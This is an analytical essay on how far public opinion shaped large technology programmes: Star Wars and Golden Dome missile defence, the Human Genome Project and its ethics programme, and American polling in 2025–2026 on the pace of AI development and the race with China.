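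On 13 May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defence secretary, announced "the end of the Star Wars era". The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization became the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, whose first task was to protect troops abroad from short-range missiles. By then the government had spent about $30 billion on SDI. The Soviet collapse at the end of 1991 and the change of president are enough to explain the decision. Public pressure to end the programme had never been strong, and nothing suggests that it grew in 1993.

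### Did the Soviet Union race?

Many Americans expected SDI to provoke the Soviet Union. In a March 1985 Harris poll, 75% agreed that once a working defence seemed likely, the Soviets would go "all-out" to build weapons that could beat it. Of the physicists surveyed in 1986, 83% thought the Russians could find effective countermeasures.

Official Soviet documents support the second expectation better than the first. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that Soviet leaders worried about the American programme but soon identified ways to avoid matching it. They concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which would cost much less than a shield. Soviet designers did have projects for lasers in orbit, some begun in the 1970s. A mock-up of one laser station failed to reach orbit in May 1987,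 and the Soviet Union never built a working version.

Podvig also disputes the popular claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union or forced it to make concessions. In his account, the programme made arms talks harder and did not stop the Soviets from developing new missiles. The talks progressed after Gorbachev decided in early 1987 to stop making limits on SDI a condition for signing any other agreement. That December, he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

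Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, his Potomac Institute study of Reykjavik, draws on memoirs, interviews and Soviet archives, and describes a history of deception, misunderstanding and missed opportunities. He had an obvious stake in the programme being seen as important. The two accounts can still both be partly right, since a threat can worry leaders and shape a negotiation without causing them to spend much in response.

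The Soviet response weakens the argument that the United States needed SDI to compete with the Soviets. American supporters had warned that the Soviets were ahead, and in May 1985, 34% of the public believed this, while 26% thought the Soviets were behind. If Congress had given Reagan all the money he asked for, the United States would have been responding mostly to its own estimates of the Soviet program.

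### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national shield on 27 January 2025, a week into his second term. He soon named it Golden Dome, and that May he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so no agreement like the one Nunn defended now prevents it from putting weapons in space.

Cost estimates for Golden Dome now differ widely. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects to spend $185 billion. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that in May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space as the largest item. The office said an objective estimate was impossible because the Pentagon had not defined the system. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who had requested the study,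 called Golden Dome a "massive giveaway to defense contractors" in his office's *CBO Tells Merkley*.

Polls on missile defence look much as they did under Reagan. The Reagan Institute's 2025 survey found 68% in favour of spending more on Golden Dome and 26% against, according to Breaking Defense's *Poll finds increasing support for international engagement, Golden Dome spending* (2025). The institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted just after the November midterm elections, again reports a majority for investing in the system. The institute promotes Reagan's policy of peace through strength, and the survey's advisers include the head of the Aerospace Industries Association.

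The same survey found a majority for higher defence spending, even after people heard how it compared with other federal priorities. In July 2026, YouGov had asked Americans about a rise from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, and 55% were opposed and 30% in favour. Neither question was about whether Golden Dome was worth its cost. Polls from the 1980s suggest that support for the system would drop a good deal if pollsters mentioned $1.2 trillion, but not necessarily below half.

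Congress had approved roughly $24 billion for Golden Dome by May 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). That is close to what SDI received in total, without adjusting for inflation. Much of the money came through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion, and again put $17.1 billion of it into a reconciliation bill instead of the annual defence appropriation. Reconciliation avoids the yearly bargaining in which Congress trimmed SDI's funding, but the money depends on the bill passing.

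Public opinion has not limited the programme so far. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* that many members of both parties think the whole bill, which would give the Pentagon $350 billion, is excessive on top of the $1.07 trillion the appropriations committees have already approved. In August the head of the programme warned that there would be "no Golden Dome" unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November a Republican-led committee cut the request in a draft bill and complained that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

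The appropriators objected to how the administration had asked for the money. Their complaint implies that they wanted the system to succeed, and it does not mention voters. On 23 November the White House asked for $5 billion in the next stopgap funding law, because the current one, which expires on 11 December, gives Golden Dome no new money and production would otherwise have to stop.

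## Did the public have any say over the Human Genome Project?

Most people had probably not heard of the Human Genome Project when Congress began funding it at the end of 1987. Pollsters asked Americans about it far less than about Star Wars, which had come up in dozens of polls by the end of 1985. Nearly all of the project's loud opponents were biologists worried about their own funding, and they changed it more than voters did. Public unease about genetics had smaller effects. It helped bring about an ethics budget in the United States and delayed the European Community's programme by about a year.

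### The argument about Japan

In 1981 Japan's Science and Technology Agency put the biophysicist Akiyoshi Wada in charge of automating DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, along a strand of DNA. Seiko, Fuji Photo and Hitachi joined the project. Wada hoped for machines that could read a million bases a day (the human genome has about three billion). Late in 1986 he visited the United States to propose an international network of sequencing centres. He also hoped that foreign interest would embarrass Japan's Ministry of Finance into giving him more money, a common tactic in Japan known as *gaiatsu*.

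Supporters of an American project cited Wada's work as a warning and told Congress that Japan was five years ahead in a crucial technology, according to *Honest Jim and the Genome*, from Robert Cook-Deegan's book on the politics of the project. Representative David Obey of Wisconsin, who sat on the committee that funded the National Institutes of Health (NIH), expected the argument to become one of "them versus us". Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico called gene mapping a "very, very significant competitive situation" with the Japanese. Congressional staff discussed forbidding scientists to buy Japanese instruments with federal grants, but no ban followed.

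The Japanese lead was mostly imaginary. By 1989, after eight years of work, Japan's machines could read about 10,000 bases a day, a hundredth of Wada's goal. In 1990 the Japanese government spent $5 million to $7 million on genome research, less than a tenth of the American figure. American officials knew Japan was far behind. When Japan proposed cooperating on genome research in April 1989, the White House science office declined because the United States was so far ahead.

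Other motives explain the American funding better than fear of Japan does. Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* lists four promises that won support for the project: tools against disease, a continued lead in biotechnology, national prestige and a cultural achievement that people would admire for centuries. Fear of Japan supported only the promise about biotechnology and perhaps the one about prestige. Domenici also had a local reason to support the project. At a meeting in May 1987 he asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" The two national laboratories in his state worked mainly on nuclear weapons, and biology offered them a new mission.

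The rivalry that mattered most was between two American agencies. Charles DeLisi, who ran health research at the Department of Energy, started planning a genome project in December 1985, partly to raise the department's standing in biology. NIH funded far more genetics research and did not want to lose the field to the department. Cook-Deegan thinks NIH would almost certainly have moved more slowly without this challenge. He directed a study of the project for Congress and later worked in the NIH genome office, so he knew the participants well and admired some of them.

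James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of the NIH genome programme in October 1988. In June 1989 he told the Japanese scientist Yoji Ikawa at a Moscow conference that Japan must spend more on genome research or the United States might make it harder for Japanese scientists to use databases and research materials. In the *Letter from James D. Watson to Kenichi Matsubara* (1989), dated 14 July, he declined an invitation to Japan and urged its government to pay more. When the letter became public, he told *Science* that "if there is going to be war, I will fight it".

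Watson feared that Japanese companies would use published American results to make products without sharing the cost of the research, which is different from fearing that Japan would win the race. Many scientists thought his remarks went too far. Shapiro (1989), a geneticist in Los Angeles, called them "arrogant and offensive" in a letter to the president of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of scientists. Some Japanese researchers privately hoped the insult would work as *gaiatsu*, or foreign pressure on their government. Japan's spending rose to about $15 million in 1991, but the United States spent about $160 million.

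The dispute about sharing outlasted Watson, who left in 1992. In 1996 the main sequencing laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to release new sequences every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and that Japan, Germany and France had to adapt to the new rules. Two years after the meeting, Collins, Patrinos and Morgan (1998), representing NIH, the Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, sent Matsubara a formal warning letter. By then the countries were partners arguing over how to run a joint project.

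### The race with Celera

The competitor that eventually sped up the project was an American company. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new firm, soon named Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome in about three years. The public project had been aiming for 2005, but Francis Collins, Watson's successor, moved the deadline to 2003 and promised a rough draft much sooner. In June 2000 the two sides announced at the White House that they had sequenced about 90% of the genome. Before publishing, they negotiated at length over access to Celera's data. In The Scientist's *Negotiating the Human Genome*, a member of Celera's scientific advisory board joked that peace talks between Israelis and Palestinians had "nothing on" these negotiations. The two sides published their results in February 2001.

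No government feared that another country would finish first, so the Human Genome Project was not a technology race between states. It still concerned the public directly, since the company Celera planned to charge for access to its data, while the government's scientists gave theirs away. In March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that the raw sequence should be freely available to scientists everywhere. The pressure for this came from scientists and the Wellcome Trust, and there is little sign that voters had asked for it.

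### What people had heard

In 1987, as Congress was considering the first genome budget, its Office of Technology Assessment published a survey on biotechnology. The polling firm Harris had interviewed almost 1,300 adults the previous autumn. Most said they had heard little or nothing about genetic engineering, yet about two-thirds expected it to make life better and about eight in ten wanted research to continue. Roughly four in ten thought it morally wrong to change the genes of human cells, but more than eight in ten approved when the interviewer gave a reason, such as curing a fatal inherited disease.

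The survey did not ask whether the government should spend $3 billion on reading the genome. People who approved of cures might have approved of the project, since its supporters promised cures, but they might also have preferred to spend the money on hospitals. Polls in the 1990s found a similar mixture. In a 1992 Harris poll for the March of Dimes, a birth defects charity, about nine in ten Americans approved of gene therapy, though most said they knew little about it.

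By the time of the White House announcement in June 2000, CNN and *Time* were polling Americans about the project itself. They found that 46% expected its results to be harmful and 40% expected them to be beneficial, while 41% thought the project was morally wrong and 47% did not. These results are no better than many of the poll figures for Apollo, and a critic could reasonably have used similar figures against the project ten years earlier. In 2000 they had no bearing on the decision because the scientists had nearly finished.

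Cook-Deegan writes that the public was still "largely ignorant" of the project after three years. He partly blames the scientists, few of whom explained to non-scientists why taxpayers should support it. No patients' group campaigned for it the way groups had campaigned for cancer or AIDS research. In mid-July 1990, the four government offices that opponents were lobbying most heavily told him they had received thirty or forty letters about the genome. The White House science office had received roughly ten times as many letters about the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator planned for Texas.

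This silence does not amount to consent, because people can consent to a programme only if they know roughly what it involves and have some way to refuse. Even acquiescence requires knowing that the programme exists. Most Americans were indifferent to the genome project because they had not heard of it or did not see how it would affect them. Supersonic airliners had broken windows and frightened people in their homes, whereas the likely harms from genetics, such as losing a job or health insurance because of a test result, would come later and to one person at a time.

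A better argument is that the public consented indirectly. Americans strongly supported medical research, and for most of the 1980s Congress gave NIH more than President Reagan requested. Voters could reasonably leave the choice of projects to Congress and NIH. But Congress did not examine this choice very closely. In 1987 the House committee proposed $30 million after NIH's director asked for it, the Senate proposed $6 million, and the two chambers settled near the middle. Committee staff later told Cook-Deegan that the decision had caused so little argument that they hardly remembered it.

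### Biologists against the project

The first serious opposition appeared in June 1986, at a meeting of geneticists at Cold Spring Harbor, the New York laboratory that Watson directed. Walter Gilbert, who had won a Nobel prize for helping to invent DNA sequencing, estimated that reading the genome would cost $3 billion, or a dollar a base. The geneticist David Botstein warned his colleagues against becoming "indentured" to mindless sequencing and giving up their freedom to decide which questions mattered. The audience, many of whom thought the Energy Department's plan would take money from their own research, applauded loudly.

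Botstein and several other sceptics then joined a National Research Council committee that redesigned the project. Its February 1988 report recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, starting with maps of the chromosomes and leaving large-scale sequencing until it became cheaper. NIH's advisers also insisted on studying simpler organisms as well as people. Most of the critics on the committee ended up supporting the new version. Expert dissent had turned a plan to start sequencing at the Energy Department's laboratories into a broader programme with NIH as the larger partner.

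A second revolt came in 1990, when young biologists were finding grants harder to win. The share of new grant applications that NIH funded had fallen from about a third to about a quarter. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to senators and officials that the genome project was "mediocre science and terrible science policy", and sent copies to about 500 scientists. Others organised a similar campaign by email, and microbiologists at Harvard Medical School published a critical article in *Science*. At first the letters ran four or five to one against the project, but supporters wrote back, and by mid-August the two sides were nearly even.

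Critics blamed the genome project for a shortage of new NIH grants that had largely other causes. NIH had lengthened its grants from 1986 so that scientists could spend less time on applications, which tied up money that would otherwise have gone to new grants, and each grant had also become more expensive. *Honest Jim and the Genome* estimates that about three-quarters of the genome budget was money that NIH would not otherwise have received, while a quarter came out of a single NIH institute's genetics programme. The critics were therefore partly right about that institute, but cancelling the project would not have solved the general shortage.

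The House cut $36 million from NIH's $108 million genome request for 1991 because its committee was protecting small grants by cutting research centres throughout NIH. The letter writers do not seem to have caused the cut, since the committee's staff had not heard of their campaign until Watson and a reporter from *Science* mentioned it. The Senate restored the money, and the final budget was about $90 million, 50% more than the year before. Rechsteiner flew from Utah to testify at a Senate hearing that July, but senators had moved it earlier and he arrived after it was over.

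Public concern did surface in that budget fight. At the House hearing, Obey asked Watson how he could be sure that insurers and employers would not misuse genetic information: "What can you point to besides your personal hope". He also asked whether Congress would do any lasting damage by moving $100 million to ordinary grants instead. This was the closest the American project came to losing money because of a worry ordinary people shared. It is impossible to tell how much the worry contributed to the cut, since Obey's committee had a separate reason to make it.

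### How the ethics programme worked

At the press conference on his appointment in October 1988, Watson said that the genome office should spend some of its money studying the ethical and social effects of its work. Congress's researchers and the National Research Council had both suggested such studies, but Watson promised the money without first consulting the head of NIH. The resulting programme became known as ELSI, after the ethical, legal and social implications it studied.

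NIH set up a working group on ethics in January 1989 and invited the first research proposals in March. The group's chair was Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder (*The Gene Wars*). Wexler had written her dissertation on how people at risk of the disease live with the threat. In November 1989 Senator Al Gore asked an Energy Department official whether his department would also set aside money for ethics. The official said it had not done so, and Gore told him that the money would show whether the department was serious. Watson warned the department that if it did not pay, "Congress will chop your head off". The department agreed to spend 3% of its genome budget on ethics.

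NIH also began by setting aside 3% of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and raised the share to 5% in 1991. In 1993 Congress required by law that it be at least 5% (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). By the end of the 1999 budget year, NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Energy Department $18.2 million. Wexler called the programme the largest in biomedical ethics in the country and probably in the world.

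The Human Genome Project's ethics programme spent most of its money on academic research. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, lists grants of about $970,000 for a study of how genetic tests come into use, $518,000 for one on insurance, $261,000 for theological questions about the genome and $206,000 for heredity in American popular culture. The programme also paid for conferences and teaching materials, and its working group set up task forces on privacy and insurance.

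Some observers thought Watson had simply paid a "political tax" to keep Congress away from the science. People who worked with him told Hanna that he sincerely believed scientists should not settle these questions alone. He may have had both motives. Officials knew that politicians were uneasy. An aide to Senator Orrin Hatch had told NIH that the programme would be in jeopardy unless it explicitly addressed matters such as abortion after prenatal tests. Watson himself said people were afraid of genetic knowledge. He acted before opponents had organised, so this looks like rational anticipation, though of Congress's reaction more than the voters'.

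The more damaging criticism is that ELSI let people concerned about genetics study it but gave them no power over it. Hanna points out that the working group could not make policy and had no clear way to pass its findings to anyone who could. In 1992 a House committee made the same complaint and called for an independent body. The working group also did little about commercial interests in the research, because some members assumed that other NIH staff were handling the subject. Gene patenting then became the project's first major policy dispute and contributed to Watson's resignation.

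Later events supported the point about power. In 1996 Collins vetoed the working group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, a law professor who had succeeded Wexler as chair, resigned and accused his office of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said there had to be limits, since it was "not a free-standing commission". Andrews's temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, asked why the split between sequencing and social questions should be 95 to 5: "What about 50:50?" The remaining members resigned after an outside review, and the group had ceased to exist by 1997, though the grants continued.

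The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) program constrained the project only by redirecting about 5% of the NIH genome budget. Nothing suggests that it ever delayed the sequencing.

### The law of 2008

Defenders of ELSI can reply that its task was to identify harms early enough for others to prevent them, not to slow the science. The best example is genetic discrimination. The working group's insurance task force reported in 1993 that insurers should not use genetic information to deny anyone health coverage. Two years later the working group joined a breast cancer organisation in recommending specific legal protections. The lawyer George Annas used an ELSI grant to draft a model privacy law. Dolan and colleagues, who work in the field and depend on its funding, count that draft among the programme's achievements.

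Representative Louise Slaughter of New York introduced a federal bill against genetic discrimination in 1995. President Clinton banned such discrimination in federal employment in 2000, and Collins lobbied Congress for a wider law. In May 2008 President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which forbids health insurers and most employers to use people's genetic information against them. The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

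ELSI probably made the law better informed and gave its supporters a ready-made proposal, but the law might have passed without it. Some states had acted early in the 1990s, and fear of insurers was already widespread. The law finally passed 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House, after business groups had resisted earlier versions for thirteen years. Almost nobody in Congress wanted to vote against the public on this subject, but for years few members felt much pressure to vote at all. The law also came five years after the genome project ended, and it regulated how insurers and employers used genetic information, not the research itself.

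### Predictive medicine in Europe

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had a bigger political fight over a much smaller programme. In 1988 its executive body, the European Commission, proposed genome research under the title "Predictive Medicine". The Commission argued that doctors could protect people from illnesses to which they were genetically vulnerable and, where appropriate, prevent them from passing those vulnerabilities to their children.

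That last aim alarmed many Germans in particular. Some scientists who had promoted racial hygiene under the Nazis later held university posts in human genetics, and German authors were just beginning to write openly about it. The European Parliament's research committee asked Benedikt Härlin, a member of the German Green Party, to examine the proposal. His report attacked it for its echoes of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Conservatives from other countries shared some of his concerns. In 1989 the commissioner responsible for research, Filippo Maria Pandolfi, suspended the plan while his staff rewrote it.

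The new version, called "Human Genome Analysis", set aside 7% of its budget for ethical, social and legal studies, a larger share than in the United States. It also promised to keep genetic information confidential and excluded genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Member governments approved it on 29 June 1990, after a delay of about a year.

The rewritten programme kept its budget of 15 million European currency units, worth a little over $15 million, and most of its research on mapping. Nobody had planned to alter inherited genes, so excluding that work did not limit the scientists. The practical results of the dispute were a delay, a new name and an ethics budget. The dispute also changed the programme's official purpose, which no longer included influencing who inherited which genes. That may have mattered later, because a programme's stated purpose can help officials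 decide which projects to fund. Unlike American critics, Härlin and his allies had a formal stage at which elected politicians examined the programme's purpose as well as its cost.

The delay probably did little to slow European genetics as a whole. Britain, France and Italy were already paying for their own work, and the Community's budget was no larger than theirs. The public had more influence inside Germany, where the main research council turned down a national genome project in 1987 and several later proposals failed. Modest grants continued, at about five million marks a year. *Honest Jim and the Genome* attributes part of Germany's slow start to the legacy of eugenics, and reports that Heinz Riesenhuber, the German research minister, supported the European programme partly because human genetics was so hard to fund at home.

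## What does the public think of the AI race?

Few Americans had heard of the Human Genome Project when Congress began paying for it, but many already use artificial intelligence (AI). Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, and most also think it matters that the United States leads the world in it. These views conflict less than they seem to, and few people put either first when they vote.

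### The pace of development

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump had argued against slowing down because China would gain an advantage. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, but this is weak evidence that the public rejected his argument, because his approval on everything else was about as low.

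The pollsters also asked how important six goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most gave that rating to economic growth and to limiting harm to the environment. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with countries such as China, the lowest-ranked goal. People rated each goal separately and could have called all of them very important, so the order is more informative than the percentages.

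People can mean many things by "too fast". A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A Utah teacher who uses AI to write assignments worried about its effect on children, and didn't think "they're doing it, so we have to do it" was a sensible reason to compete with China. In *Proceed with Caution*, Whittaker (2026) similarly found that people worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. The findings come from a July survey of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centre-left think tank.

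Most people who want AI to slow down seem to want rules rather than a halt. In a late September Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for caution, so its finding that only about a fifth would choose a ban is more credible than if an AI company had published it.

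### How much does American leadership matter?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted between 22 and 28 June, that asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important.

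A year earlier, a survey by the research institute RAND had seemed to find much more enthusiasm. RAND questioned 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to learn whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that the answer was "a resounding yes".

The two surveys agree fairly closely, although their headline findings differ. RAND asked for a rating from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), and its majority is the 72% who chose 6 or more. Only 44% chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" to its top two answers gives 77%, close to RAND's 72%. The scales do not match exactly, so the closeness is partly luck. But someone who chose 6 out of 10 probably does not think American leadership is crucial, and fits better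 in Pew's "somewhat" group.

Neither question included trade-offs, so the answers don't show whether people who call leadership very important would accept a higher electricity bill, a lost job or weaker safety rules for it. Americans have generally liked space exploration in principle but objected to paying for it, and the same may be true of leading in AI.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 72% again chose 6 or more. People who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concludes that the worry comes from people's general view of China and has little to do with AI. That would fit the Cold War evidence that Americans who disliked the Soviet Union more wanted to spend more on defence.

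Many Americans believe that China is winning. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two countries were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Those who put China ahead are probably mistaken, since American companies make the strongest models. In 1985 many Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet missile defence.

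In Pew's figures by party and gender, the groups more likely to think China is ahead are less likely to consider American leadership important. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing made people want to race. Among Democrats and people who lean towards them, 43% think China is ahead and 34% call American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 30% and 54% of Republicans. Women differ from men in the same way. These are averages for large groups, which differ in many other ways, and they do not show how an individual's two answers are related. Still, they suggest that telling people China is ahead may not be enough to make them want to go faster.

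Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* combines two surveys, one from spring 2026 and one from later, that together covered the effects people expected AI to have in 13 areas. Only medical research had more optimists than pessimists. For "U.S. competition with China", negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 38 percentage points. What the pessimists meant is unclear. Some may expect China to gain, which is a reason to speed up, while others may fear a more dangerous rivalry, which is a reason to slow down.

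### Rules or the lead?

Change Research, a polling firm that has worked for many Democratic campaigns, surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less keen on rules than other voters, but even with this trade-off in the question, more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

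The firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025, and a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. In the same survey, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development. These views are compatible, since a person can want both leadership and safety, and majorities will favor each when asked about them separately.

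Pew found that 77% of American adults thought American leadership in AI was at least somewhat important, and AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. If opinion did not change much in the three months between the polls, at least about 41% of American adults hold both views, because 77 and 64 add up to 41 more than 100.

In other polls that made people choose between speed and caution, larger majorities chose caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans a similar question in June 2024, and TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose "a careful controlled approach".

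Questions like these probably exaggerate the public's caution. Few people would choose to do anything important "as fast as possible", the alternative the institute offered, and most people like the word "careful". The institute also described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, so someone who was mainly afraid of China could have picked it. In a second question, 23% wanted the United States to build a powerful AI system as fast as possible to outpace China. Another 50% wanted it to use its advantage to stop any country from building one, through safety restrictions and tests, an answer that assumed the United States would stay ahead.

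Change Research's question presented the trade-off more fairly because it mentioned the consequence that opponents of regulation warn about, but it said only that China might take the lead. Support for strict rules would probably have been lower if the question had said that China certainly would, and nobody knows how likely that is.

Most Americans choose rules on AI, whereas in the 1980s a narrow majority chose a missile shield when pollsters made them pick between it and an arms agreement. But opinion on the shield seems to have moved towards Reagan after the Reykjavik summit, so today's majority might shrink if a president made a stand on the AI race. Trump is less well placed to do that than Reagan was. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI.

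### Pollsters with a cause

Some of the organisations that pay for these polls want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute advocates more cautious AI development, and Third Way wants Congress to regulate technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project, by contrast, is a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China. It sponsored Gallup research that found Americans favour US progress in AI but put rules on safety and data security first. The second finding may have been less welcome to the sponsor.

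Sponsors mostly influence polls through the questions they choose and the results they emphasise. We can check for this by comparing their results with those of pollsters who have less at stake. The AI Policy Institute's 75% for caution in 2024 is close to the eight in ten that Fox News found, though Fox's audience leans towards the president's party. Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake, found even more support for safety standards.

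In September 2026, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters. The AI industry had made Bores one of its main targets during his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of respondents said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than AP-NORC found later that month. Respondents also put AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The result is probably accurate, because Bores had reason to hope for a better one.

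### How much voters care

Several pollsters have measured how important AI is to voters, and the results depend heavily on the format of the question. In Gallup's long-running *Most Important Problem* series, people answer in their own words the question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the country's biggest issue from a list. AP-NORC asked about each issue separately in a second poll of 1,119 adults in October, with results reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

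| Date in 2026 | Format of the question | Result for AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Biggest issue, from a list of 16 (Echelon Insights) | 1%, or 4% with second choices | Cost of living, 29% |
| July | One issue for candidates to discuss, in own words (Pew Research Center) | Under 4% | The economy, 29% |
| September | Most important problem, in own words (Gallup) | 1% named computers or technology | Economic problems, 31% |
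| October | Whether the issue is among the most important to their vote (AP-NORC, in EconoTimes) | 35% | The economy, 85% |

Harbath cites an even higher figure. In a Rainey Center poll, 81% of voters said it was essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question can overstate concern about AI, because voters could say yes without giving anything up and because it combined AI with jobs, which people care about anyway. The open questions can understate that concern, because a worker who expects to lose a job to AI may say "unemployment", which Gallup will count under the economy.

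AP-NORC's 35% is perhaps the best estimate of how many people would at least consider AI when voting, and the figures near 1% are perhaps the best estimate of how many put it first. Most of those who consider AI will also consider the economy, which 84% of registered voters told Pew was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). A candidate with an unpopular position on AI and a popular one on prices could expect to keep most of these voters.

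The public is no more concerned about China than about AI. At most 1% of the people Gallup interviewed in any month between March and September 2026 named the situation with China as the country's most important problem. In this respect the AI race is closer to the Moon race, which few Americans made a priority, than to the defence build-up of the early 1980s.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), published in the spring, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of these staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Politicians who set policy with the next election in mind therefore had little reason to adjust their AI policies. But staff can be slow to recognise an emerging issue. Few senators expected the SST to matter in 1970 until environmental groups made it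 an issue, and proposed data centres now give many people a local reason to think about AI.

### Party and age

Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in a poll taken 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but the parties disagree more about China and the environment.

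The gap between the parties may be widening. Republicans and Democrats gave the same answer in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, when a Democrat was president and AI policy was not yet closely tied to either party. That poll used a different question, so the comparison is weak. If AI becomes a party issue, Republicans who have doubts about the pace may feel some pressure to support a Republican president's race, as voters of both parties have often supported their own party's president on other subjects.

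Neither party currently has a clear lead in public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people who identify with a party thought their own side was better at handling it. A voter who wants slower development cannot easily tell which candidate to choose, which makes it harder for public opinion to have an effect through elections.

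Age divides Americans more than party does on how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. Pew found that 56% of adults aged 65 and over considered it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Younger people are also more worried about the speed of development. Older Americans vote at much higher rates, so voters are probably somewhat keener on the race than adults as a whole.

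### What has changed since 2025

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI while using it more. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and seven in ten thought it would reduce the number of jobs.

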